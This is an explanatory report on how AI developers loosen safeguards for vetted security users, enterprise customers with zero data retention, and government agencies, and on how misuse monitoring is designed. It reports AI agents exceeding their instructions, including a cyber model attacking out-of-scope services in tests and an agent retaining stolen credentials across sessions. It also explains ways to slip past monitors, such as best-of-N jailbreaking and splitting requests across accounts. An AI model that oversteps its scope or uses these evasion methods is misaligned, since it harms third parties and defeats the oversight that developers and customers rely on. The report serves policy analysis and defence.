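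Specialists have gained a good deal from the retrained models. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps told OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished in under a day work that earlier models had not solved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI used the same model to find two flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and Google issued a fix. Riley reports that an early campaign with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that its maker, Mozilla, rated high severity.

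As its general models improved, OpenAI stopped extending Blue's exemption to all of them. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, and it rated the model Critical at launch. Blue users get reduced refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but they get standard safeguards on Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, where only Red customers get reduced refusals. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that OpenAI makes some of Astra's cybersecurity capabilities less accessible than others.

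An independent researcher with Blue therefore goes through the identity check and buys the security key, but still faces the same blocks on Astra as an anonymous member of the public. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers, so this may change.

### What replaces the missing blocks

Some controls for vetted users are meant to keep out unauthorized people. The physical security key is the strongest of these for individual accounts. OpenAI announced in August that it would require one, but existing users had until 1 October to comply and could keep using models with reduced refusals in the meantime.

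A physical key protects a person signing in, but a customer's software identifies itself with an API key, which anyone can copy. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI reduces this risk by accepting API requests only from networks it has approved in advance, unless it agrees otherwise. This stops a thief from using a copied key from an unapproved network, but might not stop one who has already broken into the customer's network.

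Other controls limit where an exemption applies. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for programmers, approval for Blue is valid only for a particular person or service, project, model and product. If an exemption covered a whole security company, customers OpenAI hasn't vetted could reach the less restricted model through the company's help chatbot. OpenAI tells organisations to enable Daybreak only in internal projects, and it bans them from reselling access or building it into products for outsiders.

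OpenAI makes an exception to that ban for selected partners. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies that may put the models into security products and services. When a partner sells a managed service, OpenAI expects the partner's own trained staff to operate the model and the customer to receive the results, so the model's operators are still vetted. A product with the model built in offers less assurance, because the partner's customers may decide what material the model works on.

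Users must also promise to work only on systems they own or have permission to test. The promise gives OpenAI grounds to expel anyone who breaks it, but it won't stop a determined liar, so the company relies on automated systems to monitor API traffic to its most cyber-capable models. OpenAI may suspend access if suspicious activity passes a threshold.

Developers exempt specialists from the blocks because their legitimate work resembles misuse, which also makes them hard to monitor. An authorised attack on a bank looks much like a criminal one, so a monitor that only searches for attacks will constantly flag approved work. It is more likely to detect a change in behaviour, such as a malware analyst who starts probing hospital networks at 3 a.m. OpenAI acknowledges that it is still calibrating its monitoring systems and that they may occasionally flag legitimate research.

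None of this protects against an agent that exceeds its instructions while working for an honest user. OpenAI also recognises that danger and has tried to train its newest specialist model to avoid it. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as staying within the scope that researchers set.

To test this, OpenAI gave the model a hard assignment and made the supporting services around it easy to break into. Attacking any of these services counted as a violation. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked them in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Riley reports that OpenAI observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber after adding the instructions.

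This is a large improvement on a test designed to provoke misbehavior, and ordinary assignments probably provoke less of it. But OpenAI designed the test around a known failure, the July break-in at Hugging Face, and a model that avoids one kind of failure may still be prone to another. On the day it announced these results, OpenAI was also opening the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer. Safety instructions may well lower that model's rate too, but its users have more reason to set up their own limits.

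OpenAI leaves much of that work to these customers. Through its vetted access programme, it decides who may use a model, but it does not configure the customer's tools or test environment. It advises customers to run security work in a sandbox, away from sensitive systems and the open internet. In August it "strongly" encouraged, but did not require, Codex users to let an automated reviewer check risky actions before the agent takes them. Even experienced teams can get this wrong, as Anthropic and Irregular did when their test agents reached real companies.

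Reading an agent's written reasoning as it works may help catch such mistakes. But according to Campus Technology, Astra is harder to monitor this way under some adversarial conditions, even though it behaves better overall than its predecessor. A customer who lifts the blocks on Astra should therefore also watch what the agent does, such as which machines it contacts.

### Stolen and borrowed access

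The forum group that reportedly got into Mythos Preview in April 2026 had never been through Anthropic's vetting, so stricter vetting of partner organisations would have made little difference. Controls that apply each time someone uses the model would have been more useful.

Which of these measures would have worked depends on how the group got in. If its members had copied a password or an API key, a rule that accepted requests only from approved networks would probably have stopped them. If they had worked through an approved company's own systems, that rule would have let them in, and the company would have needed separate permissions for each person and a physical key at each sign-in. Even those would fail if an approved employee deliberately lent out their access. In that case, the best hope would be for somebody to read the logs promptly and notice unfamiliar behaviour.

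Someone who steals an exempt login does not have to get past the classifiers, as they would with an ordinary login. They may also attract less suspicion, because the account's owner is expected to ask about exploits.

The risk grows with the number of accounts. If each account has a chance *q* of being stolen in a given year, and thefts are independent, the chance that thieves steal at least one of *n* accounts is

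1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

Suppose *q* is 1 in 1,000, an invented figure. The chance of at least one theft is then about 4% with 40 accounts and about 95% with 3,000. Forty organisations may have thousands of employees between them, so Anthropic's early programme was less tightly closed than one with 40 individual users.

This doesn't settle the case for keeping programmes small. Three thousand defenders can repair far more software than 40, and each may benefit the public. But a developer that admits thousands should expect to lose control of some accounts and plan for it. Better vetting cannot prevent every theft, so the harm depends largely on how quickly the developer notices a theft and how much the thief can do before then. Limiting an exemption to one project and one field gives a thief less to exploit.

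Noticing a theft usually requires logs, and Anthropic keeps them even for its approved Mythos 5 partners. For Daybreak customers with zero data retention, OpenAI adds checks that can block individual suspicious requests, sometimes partway through an answer.

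## Enterprise customers who switch off filters and log review

Banks, hospitals and law firms that buy AI models often want two changes to the standard service. Some want to relax the filters that check requests and answers in real time, because those filters sometimes block legitimate work. Many want the supplier to stop storing their traffic and reading it later. Suppliers handle these requests separately, so a customer may get one without the other.

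### Filters that work in real time

A company that moderates a social network may need a model to sort thousands of violent threats a day, and a filter for violent content would block that work. On Azure, Microsoft's filters grade harmful content by severity, and any customer can weaken them without asking anyone by raising the severity at which they block.

Microsoft lets only customers with an account team or in an eligible programme apply to turn a filter off fully or partly. A small moderation company may therefore have to keep a filter that its largest competitor has removed. These rules cover the models that Microsoft sells directly, including OpenAI's.

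Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. Customers decide which of its filters, called Bedrock Guardrails, to set up, and configure them to suit their own content policies. Azure customers, by contrast, need permission to remove a filter.

The cloud company's filters are only part of the screening. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a support page about the company's strongest models, states that its real-time classifiers apply to all traffic and that its policies apply on every cloud that offers these models. A customer who uses Claude through Amazon or Google therefore still faces Anthropic's classifiers, whatever its cloud settings. An Azure customer that turns off Microsoft's filters still faces the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model.

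### Review of stored traffic

Abuse monitoring on Azure continues after the model has answered. Software does most of it, but a Microsoft employee may read some of the flagged prompts and answers. The employee needs a manager's approval and must use a secured workstation. For Azure services in the European Economic Area, the employee must also be located there.

A customer that has no right to show its data to Microsoft can apply for modified abuse monitoring, which ends the human review and the data storage that supports it. This application is separate from the one for filters, and Microsoft may set stricter criteria for some advanced models.

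Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate. This probably applies mainly to cases that the automated review cannot settle, since employees normally see those. Some abuse may go undetected, and an innocent customer may receive a notice of suspected abuse that nobody at Microsoft can clear up by reading the prompts. Microsoft tells these customers to be ready to respond if they want to avoid an interruption.

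A customer with both exemptions uses the model without Microsoft's filters or human reviewers. The model can still refuse requests, and automated abuse detection still runs.

OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers zero data retention (ZDR) when they buy directly, with some exceptions. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them. Anthropic may store content where it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it always keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

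The word "zero" therefore refers to the text of the conversations. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) advises buyers to ask whether the supplier also keeps metadata, telemetry and safety signals. This data has some value for safety. Without the prompts, Anthropic can still notice that an account triggered a classifier 300 times in one night, but it cannot notice a pattern among requests that did not trigger any classifier.

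The customer may have no record either. Bedrock's logging is off by default, according to AWS. If a thief uses the key of a zero-data-retention customer that never turned logging on, nobody can find out afterwards what the thief asked for.

### Why checking one request at a time misses some attacks

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of misuse split across conversations, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then later asks in a separate conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. Students and system administrators ask each of these questions every day, but together the questions may be preparation for a break-in.

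A hypothetical example shows how much the combination matters. Suppose 1 account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and a developer investigates any account with more than a 1% chance of belonging to one. Suppose also that an attacker is five times as likely as an ordinary user to send each of a series of requests. If each request counts as independent evidence, *n* of them multiply the odds that the account belongs to an attacker by 5ⁿ.

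| Requests considered together | Chance that the account belongs to an attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% |
| 2 | 0.025% |
| 4 | 0.62% |
| 5 | 3.0% |
| 6 | 13.5% |

A classifier that evaluates each message separately never gets above 0.005%, however many messages arrive. A system that keeps the account's history passes the 1% mark at the fifth request. If the attacker sends two requests from each of three accounts, each account's history reaches only 0.025%, so the developer also has to connect the accounts, perhaps because the requests from all three are about the same company's server.

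The true figures would rise more slowly because real requests are not independent. Someone who asks about a flaw in a web server is fairly likely to ask about remote access next, whether they are attacking the server or defending it. A bank's security team might send all six requests in an ordinary week. Monitoring over time catches attacks that single checks miss, but it also flags honest specialists, so someone has to distinguish them from attackers.

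Logs also help against cruder methods. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries slight rewordings of the same prompt, often hundreds of them, until one gets through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. Someone reviewing the whole series in the logs would see 300 nearly identical prompts.

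Attackers have already worked across sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation that Anthropic documented in September, which targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

### The 30-day rule

Anthropic stopped offering ZDR for its strongest models on 9 June 2026, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It calls these "Covered Models", meaning models that are substantially more capable than earlier generations and would be more dangerous if misused. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from a Covered Model for at least 30 days, then deletes them automatically unless a safety investigation or the law requires otherwise. By 9 November it had designated six Covered Models, versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos.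 Older Claude models kept their previous terms.

The rule did not affect people on consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. It applied to organisations that had negotiated zero data retention (ZDR) or used Claude under a ZDR setting on another company's cloud. Until then, a bank with such an agreement faced less scrutiny of its past requests than a student with a free account.

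Anthropic tried to make the storage tolerable. Its staff cannot read the conversations by default. Only a small group of approved reviewers may open them, through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. A company could also turn on retention in one workspace to use Fable 5 there and keep ZDR in its others, though on Azure it had to create a separate subscription.

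The rule conflicted with a selling point of Bedrock, which AWS advertises as never sharing customers' inputs and outputs with the companies that make the models. In its launch post for Fable 5, AWS told customers that they had to opt in to data sharing with the provider before they could use the model. Three days later, AWS withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at Anthropic's request to comply with a US export-control directive. InfoQ (2026) pointed out that teams that had already turned on sharing for a whole account should now restore the old setting, since the permission remained in place after they lost access to the models.

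AWS has since changed the arrangement. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores and processes the retained data itself and does not share it with outside model developers. Anthropic's guidance for Google's Agent Platform is similar: retention is compulsory for Covered Models, and the data stays in Google's cloud. Bedrock customers cannot bypass the rule by accident, because a request to a model that requires retention returns an error if the customer's account is set to retain nothing.

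### Resistance and partial reversal

Many customers would not accept the rule. According to Willing, Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the new models, and financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them because storing the data would have violated privacy requirements. Microsoft's position was a little awkward because its default Azure terms also allow its staff to read some customers' prompts.

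Anthropic had predicted in a risk report, quoted by Axios, that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". It went ahead because it considered retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across a customer's requests without letting OpenAI's staff see them. It presented the system as a way to keep offering ZDR. The next day, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic posted that his company had been building something similar with more than 100 customers. The Stack quotes him as saying that the two companies had reached the same conclusion and "the same solution".

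Anthropic announced its version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. OpenAI's preview can't have started the project, because a group of large banks had by then spent months working on the design with Anthropic. But the preview may well have prompted Anthropic to bring back ZDR for eligible Fable customers until EFS was ready, a concession it announced 13 days later.

Under the interim arrangement, Anthropic could no longer compare an eligible customer's requests over time, a protection it had called essential. Thefts of enterprise logins were among its reasons for wanting that protection. A thief with such a customer's key would still face the real-time classifiers, but could spread an attack over many sessions with little risk that Anthropic would connect them.

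Anthropic limited the concession to the Fable models, later including Fable 5.2. It excludes Mythos, so it doesn't let Mythos customers combine lifted blocks with deleted logs. Customers may use the arrangement only for their own internal business applications, which keeps out strangers who might reach the model through a customer's public product. Providers of certain products built on Claude may extend ZDR to their own business customers on terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic can also withdraw the arrangement, for instance in response to misuse. None of these conditions prevents a theft, and without stored traffic Anthropic may not find the misuse that would justify a withdrawal.

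AWS grants eligible Bedrock customers zero data retention until 31 December 2026. After that, it will retain all their traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks.

### How the two new designs work

Under Private Safety Processing, a ZDR customer's prompts and answers stay on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems examine related interactions together for misuse, such as a user repeatedly probing the safeguards, and for agents that exceed their authority, such as by continuing after being told to stop.

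When the system finds a risk, it sends the full alert to the customer and only the alert's category and severity to OpenAI, which can use them to decide whether to restrict the account. A customer that wants to appeal can investigate using its own records and choose what to show OpenAI.

EFS also leaves the traffic in the customer's cloud account, where automated systems analyse a moving window of it. They look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs that someone has stolen or leaked a login. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. Pogorelec reports that the case contains no prompts or answers, and that the customer's security team can feed it into the software they already use to track other threats. The team then looks up the conversations in the customer's storage and decides what to do.

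| | Anthropic's default 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores prompts and answers | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer | The customer, or OpenAI in an option under development |
| Who holds the encryption keys | Anthropic or the cloud provider; eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer, if OpenAI stores the data |
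| What the developer's staff receive | Flagged conversations, through controlled access | No conversations; flags go to the customer | Category and severity of each alert |
| Who reviews a flag | Approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, while OpenAI decides on enforcement |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Public beta | Previewed in August; tested with early customers |

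EFS lets customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, use their own keys, and have review done without Anthropic's staff. None of these options changes how the model behaves or what it costs, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

The designs differ most in what happens if the customer ignores an alert. OpenAI learns that an alert has occurred and can still suspend the account. Anthropic's announcement describes flags that go directly to the customer, whose people "take it from there", and mentions no separate signal to Anthropic. Anthropic can presumably still act on its real-time classifiers' results, but those classifiers evaluate each request separately.

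Both designs still keep some data. Before EFS launched, Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, objected that moving a compulsory copy is different from abolishing it. Anthropic nevertheless described EFS as giving customers the same privacy as ZDR. That is fair about who can read the conversations, since no employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can. But the copy still exists for 30 days, during which someone could steal it from the customer or a court could order the customer to produce it.

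In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's preview, Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia argues that a system cannot detect patterns of behaviour over time unless it stores some information. He considers OpenAI's design feasible because security companies have worked with derived signals for a generation, but he expects it to be hard to verify.

Customers have to trust that the automated monitor reads their data and reveals only what its operator promised. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, describes possible technical guarantees in a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Confidential computing processes data in a part of a chip that the machine's owner cannot look into. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running there. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incident handling among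 the remaining challenges. Updates are a problem because customers have to check each new version of the monitor.

A monitor cannot read encrypted traffic without access to the key, so a customer who holds the key could presumably stop the monitoring by withdrawing that access. A sensible design would then refuse further requests, as Bedrock already does when a customer's retention setting is wrong. The two companies do not explain in their announcements what would happen.

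### What had shipped by December 2026

Anthropic began supplying EFS to its first customers on Monday 23 November, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Two days later, Pogorelec described it as a public beta available on Anthropic's own platform, the AWS version of that platform, Bedrock and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry, the Azure service that offers Claude, was still to come. AWS's Bedrock documentation describes customer-held storage and keys as planned, so some features may arrive there later.

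Anthropic checks each organisation's eligibility for the public beta, and its request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that completing it does not guarantee access. A company that fails the check can still use Fable under the standard 30-day rule, so in this case the less favoured customer gets more scrutiny from the developer.

OpenAI's system is harder to assess because outsiders have only the company's August description of it. At that time, OpenAI planned to start the rollout in September and publish a technical white paper at about the same time. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that the technical detail was not public. Neither the paper nor a rollout announcement seems to have appeared by early December, though OpenAI may have given both to customers privately.

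The delay matters because OpenAI never imposed a 30-day rule on its ZDR customers. Without Private Safety Processing, OpenAI checks each of their interactions individually, which it says can miss the most serious risks.

### Who acts on a flag

The case for letting customers review their own flags is strong. A bank's security staff would know that the person asking about remote access at midnight is a colleague testing the bank's own server, while a reviewer at Anthropic would have to guess or ask. A supplier that stores the conversations of hundreds of companies is also an attractive target for thieves, even if its own employees never misuse them.

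When someone steals a login, the customer's interests usually match the public's. A bank wants to know immediately that a criminal has its key, and it can cancel the key within minutes. EFS may work better than review by Anthropic for this kind of misuse, if the customer has somebody on duty. A company without a night shift may not open the alert until morning.

Speed matters even more with agents. In Anthropic's tests, 15 real systems downloaded Mythos 5's malicious package within about an hour. Pogorelec reports that EFS can flag agents that break into external systems against their users' intentions, but someone still has to act on the flag to stop the agent. If the damaged system belongs to another company, the customer may also hesitate to investigate, because its findings could be used against it in court.

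A dishonest customer has no reason to report itself. If a criminal group set up a company that passed the eligibility check, it would learn from a Safety Case that the monitor had detected its method, and could try another. An employee who misuses the model could do the same if they also handle the alerts. OpenAI's design is better protected against both because OpenAI receives a signal that the customer cannot suppress.

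But OpenAI has to act on that signal without seeing the conversation. A hospital that studies dangerous viruses might trigger a severe biological alert for legitimate reasons. OpenAI could suspend the hospital's access, or leave it alone and risk being wrong. The hospital could settle the matter by sharing the prompts, but it bought ZDR to avoid doing that. Gogia thinks zero retention shifts the burden of investigation rather than removing it, and in a disputed case part of it returns to the supplier.

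Attacks that involve several customers may be the hardest to detect. When Anthropic holds all customers' traffic, it can compare accounts across companies. Under EFS, each customer's conversations are stored separately under separate keys, and Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether the monitor compares them. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its environment. An attacker with keys stolen from three companies, each using a different cloud, could send two of the six requests in the earlier example through each company's account. If nobody compares the three accounts, none would look more than 0.025% likely to belong to an attacker.

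## Government customers who negotiate their own limits

A government that dislikes an AI supplier's terms can bargain or buy elsewhere, as a bank can, but it also regulates the supplier. The US government, for example, buys AI models and also issued the export-control directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off Amazon's cloud in June 2026.

Military and intelligence agencies also run models on classified networks, where the developer may be unable to see how the agencies use them. The developer then has to rely on the model's training and the contract the customer signed.

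A developer can relax its limits for a government at three levels: the model's trained refusals, technical monitoring (classifiers and logs), and the usage policy. The usage policy is a written list of forbidden uses that the customer accepts by contract. It does not by itself block a forbidden use, so if an agency breaks the policy on a classified network, the model may comply and the developer may never find out.

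### What Anthropic relaxed

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company agree on different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges that the contract and the remaining safeguards are adequate to mitigate the harm. ConductAtlas' *Government Customer Contract Carve-Out* reproduces the full clause. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes such exceptions for "carefully selected government agencies". Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* repeats a Semafor report that the policy's limits on surveillance had frustrated the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

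In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and went through the same safety testing as other Claude models. Fewer refusals make sense for an intelligence analyst, who handles secret documents all day, but probably not for a member of the public who pastes one into a chatbot.

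A lawsuit later revealed what had happened at the other two levels. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a monitor in Claude Gov that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores. By January 2026, the usage policy for defence work allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban.

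Claude Gov was therefore looser than the commercial service at all three levels, especially in monitoring. The risk scores may still be useful if someone in the government reads them, but an agency that is exceeding its own authority has less reason to check them than a bank whose login has been stolen.

Relaxing one level of safeguards, such as the contract, does not relax the others, such as the model's own refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Permission in a contract would not have fixed this, so Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

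### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security and declare it a supply chain risk, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply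 Claude without the restrictions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Hegseth signed a formal designation on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the official whose memo had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement.

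They did not agree, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had acted under two statutes. On 27 August the California district court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising the government, and had penalised it without a fair hearing. She also rejected the theory that Anthropic could sabotage Claude during a military operation. Once the department has a model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, and the government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

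On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the second designation, by two votes to one. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) held that the department had lawfully excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design".

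The wording of the statutes may explain part of the difference. The California statute concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the Washington one covers "any person". The California judge also focused on what Anthropic could do to a model after delivery, which was nothing. The Washington majority worried about what Anthropic might build in before delivery, and noted that restrictions in Claude had already stopped tasks that government users requested.

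That worry is reasonable in principle, since a company that objects to a use could train its next model to refuse it. But the two bans in dispute were contractual promises that no software enforced. The department also tests each new Claude model before approving it, which would probably expose a blanket refusal but might miss a subtler one.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises its argument that the decision leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would take it. At the start of December,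 the September ruling still allowed the department to keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. The California ruling had gone against the much broader ban covering other agencies and contractors' unrelated business.

### What the other suppliers accepted

Until February 2026, Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, which gave Anthropic some bargaining power. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (23 February 2026) reported that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard. A defence official confirmed the deal, but xAI does not appear to have published its terms.

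OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline, and published part of the text. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows "all lawful purposes" but lists three uses the company will not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI runs the model only in the cloud and keeps control of its classifiers. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the department. OpenAI says it did not supply models with the guardrails off, and criticises other developers for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. The California court's later description of Claude Gov partly supports that criticism.

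OpenAI's written limits are narrower than its summary suggests. Its Pentagon contract bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control in a given case, the sentence does not forbid the use. OpenAI says the contract locks in today's laws and policies, so later changes would not matter. The published text gives a date for the department's directive on autonomous weapons, but not for the "law, regulation, or Department policy" in the sentence that sets the limit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* likewise found that an earlier statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stayed close to existing Pentagon policy and did not go as far as Anthropic's ban.

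On 2 March OpenAI announced stronger language on surveillance. The model "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the limit covers personal data the government buys. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a separate agreement. The word "intentionally" matters because one of Anthropic's fears was that Claude would collect more about Americans than its user intended.

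OpenAI's technical controls could catch some of what the contract's wording allows. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon, which a cloud-only contract rules out. This is a real obstacle, though a drone with a reliable data link might be able to use a model in the cloud. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". Outsiders cannot settle the argument because the evidence is on a classified network.

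Google followed in April with a Pentagon deal. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a source confirming the "all lawful use" standard and calls the contract more permissive than OpenAI's. According to 9to5Google, Google must "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters" when the government asks, and has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Google says AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* reports that critics find these limits largely symbolic without a veto, and that more than 600 employees signed a letter of protest. A staff revolt in 2018 made Google give up Project Maven, a military contract for analysing drone footage, but this time management did not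 back down, according to Fortune (2026).

| Supplier | Usage policy | Trained refusals | Classifiers and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Gov) | Relaxed, with two bans kept | Reduced for classified material | Scores only; Anthropic cannot see them or block requests |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with named exclusions | Kept, according to OpenAI | Kept, and run by OpenAI |
| Google | All lawful uses | Unclear | Adjustable at the government's request |
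| xAI | All lawful uses | Not public | Not public |

Anthropic had the stricter contract and OpenAI had the stricter technical controls, at least on paper. A supplier that wanted the most protection would ask for both.

### Rules for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, tried to set the same terms of use for all its AI suppliers. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) describes a draft clause from March that would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use AI systems for "any lawful" purpose. Under the draft, a system also "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

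The second provision goes further than the first. A licence changes only the usage policy, so a model could still decline a lawful request. A ban on refusals could require the supplier to retrain the model or remove its classifiers. Many of the requests that models refuse are legal to make, such as a question about how a toxin works, so a supplier could have had trouble deciding which refusals to keep.

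GSA retreated from the broad licence in a June redraft, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It issued the final clause on 1 October, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). The clause included some changes that industry groups had requested and was due to take effect on 19 October (Robles, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, 2026). The March wording is therefore evidence of what GSA first wanted, but it is a poor guide to suppliers' current obligations.

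### Who should decide what is allowed

The case for letting the government set its own limits starts with accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but voters don't choose who runs a software company. If each supplier adds its own prohibitions to those in the law, the limits on military action depend on which product an officer is using.

Vague limits are also dangerous during an operation. Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department call them in real time for an exception to a ban. An officer under attack cannot wait for a company's approval. The department also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an ongoing operation. Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use, and the California district court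 found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Even so, a commander might reasonably prefer a supplier that never questions how its product is used.

One argument for letting the supplier set limits is that it knows its product's limitations. Anthropic told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. A lawful use can still be unsafe, and a supplier that restricts it is no more taking over military command than an aircraft maker that publishes a maximum speed. Anthropic also argued that existing surveillance law did not anticipate AI, which can combine scattered, individually harmless records into a detailed picture of someone's life. The law may therefore permit uses that legislators never considered. Axios reported in April that Congress was far from passing limits of its own. On a classified network,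 the customer largely decides for itself what is lawful, and the people affected may never learn enough to object.

These arguments support the weapons ban better than the surveillance ban. Reliability is a factual question that both sides can test, and a ban based on it can end when the models improve. Whether surveillance law is adequate is a political question, on which an AI company has no special authority. But the government is also less impartial on that question, because surveillance law restrains the government.

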